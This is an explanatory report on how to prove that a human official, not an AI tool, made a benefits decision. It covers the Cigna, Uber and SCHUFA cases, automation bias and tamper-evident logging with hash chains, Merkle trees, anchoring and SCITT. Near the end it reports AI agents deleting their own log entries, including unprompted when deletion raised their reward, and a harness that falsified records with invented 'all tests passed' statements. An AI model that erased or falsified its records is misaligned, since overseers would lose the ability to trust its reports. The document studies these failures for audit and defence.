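Storage is a weak reason to leave the full text out of records of written decisions. Sharif estimates that 10,000 log records a day take up 10 to 20 megabytes. Full text needs more, but a 180-page claim with about 3,000 characters per page takes up about half a megabyte. An agency deciding 1,000 such claims a day would add less than 200 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Video takes far more space, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that busy systems can generate millions of log entries.

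Privacy is a better reason to save less. Saving the model's input creates another sensitive copy of the claimant's medical information, perhaps on a supplier's server. But the benefits agency already holds her medical file, so the copy adds few new facts about her. The agency can restrict access to the copy and log every time someone opens it.

The record also needs a deletion date. California's law requires the first draft to be kept as long as the report, which protects a person who appeals late better than a fixed six months would. The same law bars suppliers from selling or sharing the data, though they may still access it to improve their systems.

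An agency can add storage more easily than a reviewer can find time to read. A claimant's lawyer with one afternoon cannot read 180 pages of extracted text and every version of the prompt. The agency should put a one-page index at the front of the record and link each entry to the full material. The judge in the disability appeal could then reach the main findings by opening the summary, its raw version and one page of the input. The judge must also be free to search the full record, because the agency writes the index and a reader could not tell from the index alone if it left out the expired waiver or an earlier run of the model.

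## Showing that a person made the decision

The record of the disability claim would show the same name and time of refusal whether Official 2291 had studied the medical file all morning or clicked "refuse" without reading any of it. The claimant's lawyer needs evidence of what she did before she clicked.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Many US states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A doctor at the insurer Cigna refused, by letter, to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated such denials, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna's PxDx system checked each test against a list of tests the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two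 months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The number of denials is damaging even without the timings. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At one minute each, they would have taken her more than 2,000 hours, but those two months contain only 1,416.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, but did not answer detailed questions about the figures. An independent doctor later found that van Terheyden had needed the test, and Cigna paid. Other Cigna members sued in California, and The Hospitalist reports that their case relies on the 1.2-second average. PxDx was a simple matching list, but critics could use the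 same calculation against a person who approves a language model's recommendations.

### Evidence of the official's own judgment

Timings can disprove a careful review more easily than they can prove one. The official received the summary at 10:03 and refused the claim 37 minutes later. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, the medical file would take six hours to read. She had time for the summary and about 17 pages of the file. The lawyer could use this to challenge a statement that she had considered all the evidence, although she might have read the file the day before, or on paper. Even a log showing six hours wouldn't prove that she had read the file, because she might have left it open while she did something else.

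A log of the pages she opened would be more specific. If it showed that page 112 was on her screen for 40 seconds, it would establish that she had the chance to read the specialist's letter there. Edits are better evidence of thought, because to correct the drug dose she had to compare the summary with something else. A rejected suggestion shows that she was able to disagree with the tool.

Reasons in an official's own words used to be good evidence that she made the decision, but a model can now write those too. They are most convincing when they rely on a fact that is in the file but not in anything the model gave her. If her letter discusses a test result on page 140 of the file that the model's summary left out, she or someone helping her must have looked beyond the summary.

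Before showing her the summary, the agency could also make her write down the likely outcome and her main reasons in a note that the system then locks. If her final decision matched the note, that would be good evidence that the summary had not led her to it. An early draft might have helped the Quebec arbitrator in the same way, by answering the finding that he had delegated his decision. If she first wrote "likely to qualify, see page 112" and then refused the claim, the note would help the claimant instead. But she would have to read the file before seeing the summary, which would remove most of the time the tool saves. An agency might therefore require such notes only for a random sample of claims, and would have no note for the rest.

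### The Uber rulings

Uber lost a case in Amsterdam because it described a human review without showing that the review had happened. Its software flagged drivers for possible fraud, and the company closed their accounts. The drivers asked for an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Uber replied that its staff, not its software, had made the decisions.

According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber said that a specialist team investigated each alert under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as the barrister Turner (2023) reports. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that nobody had heard the drivers' side, and that the court had no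 examples or figures for cases in which the team in Kraków had spoken to a driver before making a final decision.

Uber would have needed files on individual drivers showing what the investigators looked at, what they concluded and which alerts they dismissed. The two-person rule could not replace those files, since both people may simply have followed the software.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Under that limit, companies have a reason to say that a person made the decision, and courts have a reason to ask for evidence that one did.

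In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent suspensions for low ratings. According to PPC Land (2026), the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped. Uber has appealed. It says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

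### Scores that settle the decision

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a bank refused someone a loan after receiving their credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied information. The court rejected that argument for cases where the lender draws strongly on the score. If the court had accepted it, applicants might get no explanation from anyone, since the bank may not know how the agency calculated the score.

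After this ruling, a bank employee's signature does not prove that the employee made the decision. The bank's past decisions are better evidence, particularly how often it lent to people with low scores or refused people with high ones. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

It is less clear how the ruling would apply to the disability claim, because a summary contains no score or recommendation. A tool that labelled the claim "unlikely to qualify" would be much closer to SCHUFA's.

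### Regulators' tests for meaningful involvement

UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance from March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
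- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The person must also be involved before the organisation acts on the decision, so a confirmation logged afterwards cannot replace prior authorisation. The ICO tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

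ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but ICO found evidence that some decisions were in practice solely automated. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. An average reading time for the whole process would hide how little time the manager spent on the red applications, so an employer should report the times for rejected candidates separately.

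Dutch guidance on the same subject, described in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), covers people, technology, design, process and governance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, published a self-assessment checklist in May 2026. EDPS (2026) warns that the checklist is not a formal compliance test, so an agency can't answer a hostile reviewer just by producing a completed copy.

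People with formal authority to overrule a tool may be unable to use that authority in practice. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm to classify job seekers between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could override it, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often prevented them from doing so.

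### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of finding and checking information oneself. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) cites a 2012 review of 74 papers that found it to be a "fairly robust and generic effect" across fields. It also describes three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, together involving 2,854 participants, that did not find the bias.

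The participants decided which teachers' contracts to renew. Each saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first two experiments, the difference in how much the two groups followed the prediction was small and not statistically significant. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm less than the human expert, perhaps because of a recent scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits.

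These results do not show that participants used the predictions carefully. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a person, and someone who followed every prediction blindly would have shown no difference. In the second experiment, participants did rely on the predictions selectively, and were more likely to follow a low one when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name.

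A newer experiment gives a better idea of how people work with AI drafts. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to look for harmful responses from a shopping chatbot, both with and without AI help. AI agents suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, which raised the average success rate of the attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. Participants often accepted the AI's assessments and drafts with little change. People can rely too heavily on a useful tool, and this frequent acceptance does not show whether the participants had checked the AI's work.

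Kazim and Tomlinson also cite research that found automation bias more likely when an output is hard to verify. A two-page summary is hard to check against 180 pages, particularly for omissions, because the official cannot tell from the summary where to look. They suggest that, in English law, an official who follows a system's prompt without thinking may have failed to use her own discretion or to make proper inquiries. A court would still need evidence that she followed the prompt without thinking, since the general research cannot show how one official behaved.

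### Planted errors and blind double review

A high agreement rate can mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking its output. Suppose two agencies each produce 1,000 summaries. In both, officials accept 980 unchanged and correct real errors in the other 20. To find out what its 98% acceptance rate means, each agency secretly removes an important document from another 50 summaries and counts how many of the omissions its officials notice.

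| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries accepted unchanged | 980 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |
| Real errors caught | 20 | 20 |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Estimated real errors in total | 20 ÷ 0.80 = 25 | 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 5 | 180 |

Agency A has a fairly good tool and attentive officials, while Agency B has neither. The estimates are rough. With only 50 planted errors, Agency B's true catch rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%, which would put its real errors between about 90 and 460. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An agency could inflate its catch rate by planting obvious mistakes, such as a wrong name, so someone outside the agency should choose the errors and keep the list. The test should use copies of closed claims so no claimant loses a payment because of a planted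 error.

Blind double review tests whether AI use changes the outcome. A second official decides each claim from the full file without seeing the AI summary or the first decision. Officials also disagree when no AI is involved, so the agency needs a comparison group. Suppose it assigns 400 claims at random to two equal groups. The two officials disagree on 30 of 200 claims (15%) when the first official used a summary, and on 12 of 200 (6%) when neither did. The difference of nine percentage points, or about three to 15 allowing for chance, suggests that using summaries changes some decisions.

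If the tool is very accurate, blind review may find no difference even when officials read nothing. Planted errors would expose the lack of checking. This lack of checking matters legally because, under the ICO guidance, a decision without meaningful human involvement is solely automated even if it is correct.

Neither test can show whether Official 2291 read page 112. But a court that normally presumes officials have considered all the evidence would have less reason to presume it if the officials had missed nine out of ten planted omissions.

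### Staged behaviour and staff surveillance

Measuring time and clicks can change how people work. An official who knows that the agency expects ten minutes per file can leave it open that long without reading it. Managers can also use the data to push staff to work faster. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A later ProPublica report, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues saying they could not do the cases properly in that time.

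The objection holds for minimum reading times and click counts, which are easy to fake and unpleasant to work under. It is weaker against evidence from the work itself. An official who wants to fake a reason that correctly cites page 112 has to find and understand that page, which is most of what the claimant wanted her to do. The agency could also keep detailed activity logs out of performance reviews and open them only when someone challenges a decision. It could report planted-error results for a whole team without naming anyone.

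Some of the best evidence, such as staffing figures, requires no monitoring of individuals. If the agency gives each official 12 claims in a seven-hour day, it allows 35 minutes for each. It cannot then credibly say that its officials read every 180-page file in full. The figures also show that the managers who set the workload are responsible.

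## Detecting changes to the record

Reading times, corrections and locked notes help the tribunal only if nobody at the benefits agency has altered them. In an ordinary database, an administrator can replace the summary or change its timestamp from 10:03 to 10:33 without leaving a trace.

A tamper-evident log lets someone outside the agency detect such changes, provided that person holds something the agency cannot alter.

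### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry also depends on every entry before it. If xᵢ is the hash of entry i alone, the chain value for that entry is

hᵢ = H(xᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins two values end to end, and h₀ is a row of zeros. Suppose the agency logs the arrival of the medical file, then the summary, then the refusal. If an administrator edits the summary, x₂ changes, so the recomputed h₂ and h₃ no longer match the stored values. Swapping two entries or removing one from the middle also breaks the chain, but removing the last entry leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. A reviewer can detect that removal only if she already knows the final chain value.

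Hash chains take little time to run. The software described in *AuditWeave* took 22.42 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event over 10,000 events, compared with 0.24 for a plain list. The model calls and searches it records typically take tens or hundreds of milliseconds each. In a second test, the software detected all 2,000 changes injected into its logs, 500 each of edits, swaps, deletions and insertions. *AuditWeave* presents this as a check that the code works, since the design should catch such changes. The test did not include a forger who recomputes the rest of the chain.

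### Merkle trees

A chain is awkward for a reviewer who cares about one entry. To connect an early entry to the final value of a million-entry log, she needs the hashes of nearly all the later entries, about 32 megabytes, and has to work through them in order. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until a single hash remains. With eight entries:

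| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | x₁ to x₈ |
| Pairs | a = H(x₁ ‖ x₂), b = H(x₃ ‖ x₄), c = H(x₅ ‖ x₆), d = H(x₇ ‖ x₈) |
| Fours | e = H(a ‖ b), f = H(c ‖ d) |
| Root | r = H(e ‖ f) |

If the summary is entry 3, the agency can prove it with an *inclusion proof* consisting of x₄, a and f. The claimant's lawyer runs a program that hashes the summary to get x₃, then computes b from x₃ and x₄, e from a and b, and r from e and f. If r matches a root she already holds, the log contained that exact summary when the agency computed the root. She sees three hashes from the rest of the log but none of its text.

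Each additional level doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A *consistency proof* shows that a later log still contains the earlier one, with new entries only at the end. The log's root was e when it had four entries and is r now that it has eight. The agency supplies f, and the lawyer checks that H(e ‖ f) equals r. If the agency had altered the summary in between, it could not feasibly find an f that passed this check. Logs whose length is not a power of two need a slightly longer proof.

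These two proofs come from *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), which treats the party that keeps the log as untrusted. Auditors repeatedly challenge that party to prove that particular events are still present and that the log agrees with what the auditors saw before. Earlier products relied on "write only" hardware, whose security depended on the device working correctly. Crosby and Wallach reported that their design handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second.

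The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). Companies called certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and a false certificate can help an impostor pose as a bank. Under Certificate Transparency, the authorities submit certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested. A benefits log is private, so it has no group comparable to website owners checking its entries. The agency could partly make up for this by printing an entry's hash and the day's root in each refusal letter, and giving a proof to any claimant who asks.

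### Rewriting the whole log

If the agency holds the only copy of the log and its root, it can alter the summary, recompute every later hash and give the tribunal a log that passes every check. At the speed *AuditWeave* reports for large logs, the agency could rebuild a chain of 100,000 events in about four seconds. *AuditWeave* assumes that staff and software recorded events honestly, explicitly excludes an attacker who controls the storage and recomputes the chain, and leaves a remedy to future work. Its perfect detection rate therefore gives a claimant little assurance that the agency hasn't altered the log.

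The remedy is anchoring, which means giving a copy of the current root to an independent party. Suppose the agency sends its root to an outside body at 18:00 every day. If the agency rewrites the 9 June summary after the claimant appeals in July, the new root for 9 June will not match the outside body's copy. But the official refused the claim at 10:40, so the agency had more than seven hours that day to change the entry unnoticed. Anchoring every hour, on the hour, would have cut that to 20 minutes.

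The outside body can be a timestamping authority, a service that receives only the document's hash, adds the time and signs both. Its signature is good evidence that the document existed by that time, which would have answered any suspicion that the Quebec arbitrator had backdated his draft. But it does not show that only one version existed. The agency could timestamp two summaries on 9 June, one mentioning the specialist's letter and one omitting it, and later produce whichever suited it.

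### Witnesses who compare copies

An agency could do the same with a whole log. It could show the claimant's lawyer one version and a government auditor another, each with valid hashes and its own anchored roots. The lawyer and the auditor could detect this only by comparing roots, and they may not know about each other.

Witnesses compare roots on readers' behalf. Each witness stores the last root it received from the agency. When the agency sends a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof passes. Readers ignore any root without enough signatures.

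Suppose the agency has five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two conflicting versions of the record would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, because no consistency proof can connect the two. An ombudsman, an audit office and a claimants' charity could all serve as witnesses, since they would receive only hashes, not medical files. The agency should not choose all the witnesses itself, and a witness's signature is useful only if the witness checks the consistency proof before signing.

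### Agent Flight Recorder

A recent design combines most of these parts. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a logger for AI agents that records, for each action:

- what the model proposed, and which rules the software checked it against
- who approved it, what ran and what changed
- which documents, software versions and other agents were involved

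The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It then combines the tree's root, M, with the result for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Only the combined root R and a pointer to the previous root go on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend. If someone later deletes a whole batch, the next root's pointer no longer matches the root before it in the record.

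Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a 10,000-event log in ten places and noted which layer first detected each kind of change.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

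The chain detected 90% of changes because it missed one position out of ten, the last event, which has no later event to expose a change. The Merkle tree catches a change there because the recorder has already sealed the batch. A forger who also rebuilt the tree would escape detection unless someone outside held the old root. Anchoring was the only method that exposed a second version of the record.

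The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper describes both figures as overhead, but plain logging already took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates combine measured usage with assumed fees. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave 100 seconds in which someone could alter an event before its root is anchored. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

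Labelled fields may help a reviewer as much as the hashes do. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the labelled field returned only the relevant event. But the researchers planted the incident and chose the questions, and almost all their test data was synthetic. They also didn't compare their method with a timestamping service.

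They consider a blockchain worthwhile when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust, but accept that a timestamping authority or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have. The benefits agency is effectively in the second group, because a tribunal can accept a recognised timestamping authority even if the claimant never agreed to it. Two companies in different countries, each blaming the other's AI agent for a bad order, have a better reason to use a blockchain.

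Anyone checking the log would also need to know which blockchain account belongs to which company. Under the design, each operator is supposed to publish this separately. An operator that had not done so could anchor two logs from two accounts and reveal only one of them. An operator could also delay anchoring, so someone has to watch for late roots. The recorder does not detect actions that never reached it, so a log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete.

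### The IETF's SCITT architecture

The IETF has standardised a general way to record signed statements in an outside log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes the system, called SCITT (supply chain integrity, transparency and trust). They designed it for software suppliers, who might sign a list of components or a security test, but the format accepts any kind of statement.

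In the disability claim, it could work as follows:

1. The agency signs a statement containing the hash of the decision record.
2. An outside transparency service checks the signature, applies its published rules of admission and adds the statement to a log that it can only extend.
3. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
4. The agency gives the claimant the record, the statement and the receipt.
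5. Her lawyer checks the receipt without contacting the agency or the service.

The service must also put its admission rules in the log, so an auditor can check whether it followed the rules in force at the time. Everyone with access to the log must see the same entries in the same order. This is the order in which the statements were registered, and the agency may have signed them in a different order. A reviewer therefore cannot establish whether the summary came before the refusal from their positions in the log alone.

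Birkholz and colleagues also acknowledge that an organisation can register false statements, or register some statements and withhold others. They advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service the readers trust. A court could apply that advice to the agency's evidence, but it might hesitate to reject a claimant's only copy of a document for lack of a receipt.

The architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026, according to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. By the working group's meeting on 24 July, the receipt format was also complete, and the interface for submitting statements had been approved and was awaiting publication, according to the meeting slides (IETF, 2026). The group was considering whether to wind down, take on new work or keep a register of uses by others. At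 a coding event before the meeting, participants registered one statement with two independent services and verified both receipts.

At the same event, participants had to agree on exactly which bytes to hash before any two of them could agree on a hash. One team discovered "the hard way" that it had to hash an identifier's raw bytes rather than its usual text form. JSON, a common text format, creates a related problem because it allows the same data to be written in several ways. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed binary format. An agency should keep the exact bytes and the rule that produced them. Otherwise an innocent change of format years later will look like tampering, and a hostile lawyer will treat it as tampering.

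SCITT does not specify what an AI decision record should contain. Several individuals have proposed formats, but the group has not adopted any of them. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would require a record for every action by an AI agent that moves money, changes a contract or materially affects a person's rights. A custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent would hold the log and refuse any record that did not continue the chain. The custodian's independence would help a hostile reviewer more than anything else in the draft.

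Emirdag also includes the time of the action in each chain hash, but the agent's operator supplies that time. A false time would pass every later check, so the reviewer should compare it with the time the custodian admitted the record. The draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* proposes a separate group for records of AI agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft design for it.

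### Getting a log before a court

A party that wants to use a log in court must usually show that the log is authentic, meaning that it is what the party says it is. In US federal courts, this once generally required calling a witness or getting the other side to agree. Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a written certificate from a qualified person instead.

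Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. An engineer might certify how the agency's logging system works and that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A technician might certify that the copy for the court has the same hash as the original. Under both rules, the party offering the evidence must give the other side written notice before the hearing and a fair chance to inspect and challenge the material.

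Even with a certificate, the opponent can still argue that the log is irrelevant, that its contents are inadmissible hearsay or that an entry is false. The hashes compared under Rule 902(14) will match even if someone altered the original before the technician copied it. The certifier may also work for the party producing the log. An anchored root, unlike a certificate alone, lets the other side's expert test whether anyone has altered the log since a given date.

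EU law gives timestamps from certain outside services more legal weight. Under the eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic identification and trust services, courts may not reject a timestamp just because it is electronic. If it comes from a *qualified* provider, one that a national authority has approved and supervises, the court presumes that the time is accurate and that the data has not changed since. A claimant who disputed either point would have to produce evidence against it.

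Under a 2024 amendment, courts similarly presume that the entries in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in their correct, unique chronological order. One or more qualified providers must create and manage the ledger, so an agency cannot gain this presumption by adding a hash chain to its own database. The agency could still submit that database as evidence and obtain a qualified timestamp for each day's root without moving the log.

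These presumptions concern the time, order and integrity of the data. If a misleading summary had a qualified timestamp, the claimant could still show that the summary omitted page 112. On appeal, the usual limits on evidence from outside the original record apply even if the log is authentic.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

A log that nobody can alter conflicts with laws that require organisations to delete personal data. The GDPR forbids keeping identifiable data longer than necessary and gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances. It makes exceptions, including for data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. So the agency could normally keep the disability record while an appeal was pending, but not indefinitely. If the medical file were an entry in the hash chain, deleting it would leave a gap that looked like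 tampering.

The usual answer is to keep the text outside the log and to log only a hash of the text combined with a secret random value. When deletion is due, the agency deletes the text and the random value. The chain stays valid, and the remaining hash is of little use for guessing the text.

Another method is to encrypt the text and later destroy the key. In Agent Flight Recorder, a master secret generates a key for each batch, and each batch key generates a key for each event. The agency could give a judge the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. Deletion is harder because the batch key can recreate a destroyed event key, and the master secret can recreate the batch key. The agency would have to replace both and re-encrypt whatever it still needed. An unrelated random key for each claim would be simpler, because the agency could destroy it without affecting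 anyone else's record. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies data protection law, since that depends partly on what the remaining details reveal.

Emirdag would let an organisation remove a sensitive field before signing, leaving a hash of the original value and a note of the policy that required its removal. The published format does not add a random value before hashing, so someone could guess a date of birth as easily as a medical condition from the Department for Work and Pensions' list.

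An agency can also start a new log every month and delete each old one when its retention period ends, so that it never has to edit a log. However, a single open appeal would delay the deletion of everyone else's entries from that month unless the agency first copied out the relevant record with its inclusion proof and the anchored root. The proof would still work after the rest of the log was deleted. A root on a public blockchain would be permanent, which is a good reason to anchor one root for a whole batch and never the hash of a single person's file.

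## Detecting what was left out

With an anchored log, a reviewer can tell that the entries for 9 June are the ones the agency wrote that day, but not whether the agency recorded everything it did. An unrecorded event has no hash, so it leaves no gap in the chain.

Log entries can go missing without any dishonesty, because ordinary monitoring software loses records (Theodoro, 2026, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*). Theodoro also cites research in which AI agents deleted their own log entries when asked, and did so unprompted when deletion raised their reward.

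### Choosing among repeated runs

Suppose a summary of the claimant's medical file has a 0.3 chance of favouring refusal each time the model runs, independently of the other runs. If an official who wants to refuse the claim runs it five times, the chance that at least one summary favours refusal is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. If any do, the official uses one of them and logs only that run. Every entry in the log is then true, but the other four runs are missing. The agency's temperature setting of 0 would make repeated outputs very similar, but rewording the prompt could bring the variation back.

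Hidden runs also make the surviving summary weaker evidence. Suppose each run has a 0.7 chance of favouring refusal for a second, weaker claim, compared with 0.3 for the stronger one. With a single run, refusal is favoured about 2.3 times as often for the weaker claim (0.7 ÷ 0.3), so a summary favouring refusal is some evidence that the claim is weak. If the official can pick from five runs, the chances that at least one favours refusal are 0.998 and 0.83, a ratio of only 1.2. The tribunal cannot know how much weight to give the summary unless it knows how many times the model ran.

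### What makes a claim checkable

The agency might reply that its officials run the tool only once per claim. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues set out what an outsider needs in order to check a statement like that. Before anyone reaches a verdict, the claim must specify:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
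- the rule for deciding

The conditions for a checkable statement are adapted from those under which auditors accept an engagement. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check against any record. The agency could instead state that, under manual 4.2, officials ran the tool once for each claim they refused in June 2026. It would name its own log and the model supplier's usage record as the evidence, and accept that a second run on any of those claims would contradict the statement.

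A check then ends in one of three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither of these applies, and the auditor names the missing record.

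Zhao and colleagues add three conditions that matter particularly for AI agents. The first is coverage, which means that something must rule out unrecorded violations, such as a record of every action written by someone other than the audited party. The second is authorisation. If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must connect that approval to the details of the action, such as the recipient of an email. Third, the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity.

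Signed logs alone can never justify a verdict of "supported", as a comparison of two possible histories proves. In one, officials ran the tool once per claim. In the other, they ran it twice more on the disability claim and logged neither extra run. The agency's log is the same in both, including the signatures, hashes and anchored roots, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". A stronger signature would not help, because it would cover the same entries in both histories.

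The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Without that assumption, "supported" would be even harder to justify. A hostile reviewer has more reason to question who counts as independent. In the paper's model, a mail server run by another team in the same firm counts as independent and keeps accurate records. A claimant who distrusts the whole agency would not accept its IT department as independent.

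### The email case

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The researchers narrow this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends the email. One approval may cover several documents for the same recipient.

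The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server logs the approvals it issues, and a mail gateway logs every external email and computes the hash of each attachment.

| Evidence | What it shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings only | The agent may email any address, and the firm has configured an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings do not record emails |
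| All three records for an email of 4 March | A person approved the recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later | This email complied, but the claim also depends on all the others |
| An email of 6 March to a press address | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the authorisation server's complete log contains no approval | The March claim is contradicted |
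| An email whose log entry names no approval | The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage | This email is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate fault |
| A signed agent log that passes every check | The log lists three emails and the gateway lists four | The fourth email is undecidable |

The confirmation of 6 March was not the approval the policy required. The agent's own interface recorded it, and it shows only that someone using a particular account confirmed something there. The policy required an approval naming the recipient and the attachment, issued by the authorisation server. Despite the verdict, the user may have wanted to send the email, and even a valid approval would not show that they understood what they were approving.

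The agent may have sent the fourth email in the last row by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent had sent this one. A verdict of "undecidable" is therefore useful to the firm, because it shows what to record next time. The records are invented for teaching, and nobody has yet tested how reliably auditors reach the right verdict with this method.

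### An experiment with falsified logs

The paper cites one experiment that measures the difference between an agent's own log and an outside one. An AI agent runs inside a *harness*, the software that passes the model's requests to other programs and usually writes the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record of a coding harness called aider, then made the harness falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model never wrote. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

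A separate program outside the harness kept a ledger of the messages between the harness and the model. The researchers compared the ledger with the record in both directions and found all 14 replies missing from the record and all 14 invented statements, which had no match in the ledger.

The hash chain could only score zero, because it protected whatever the harness wrote. The outside ledger scored perfectly, but the test was easy because the researchers knew what they had planted. They then set the comparison rules in advance for a harder test, which used 84 new runs of three harnesses and a model from a different company. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

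Dai and colleagues also found real omissions in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness they had not modified. It failed to save 37 of the 412 tool calls the model made. When the model sent several calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The saved record contained nothing false and no sign of a gap. The researchers also used a language model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and a model from a second company gave the same result.

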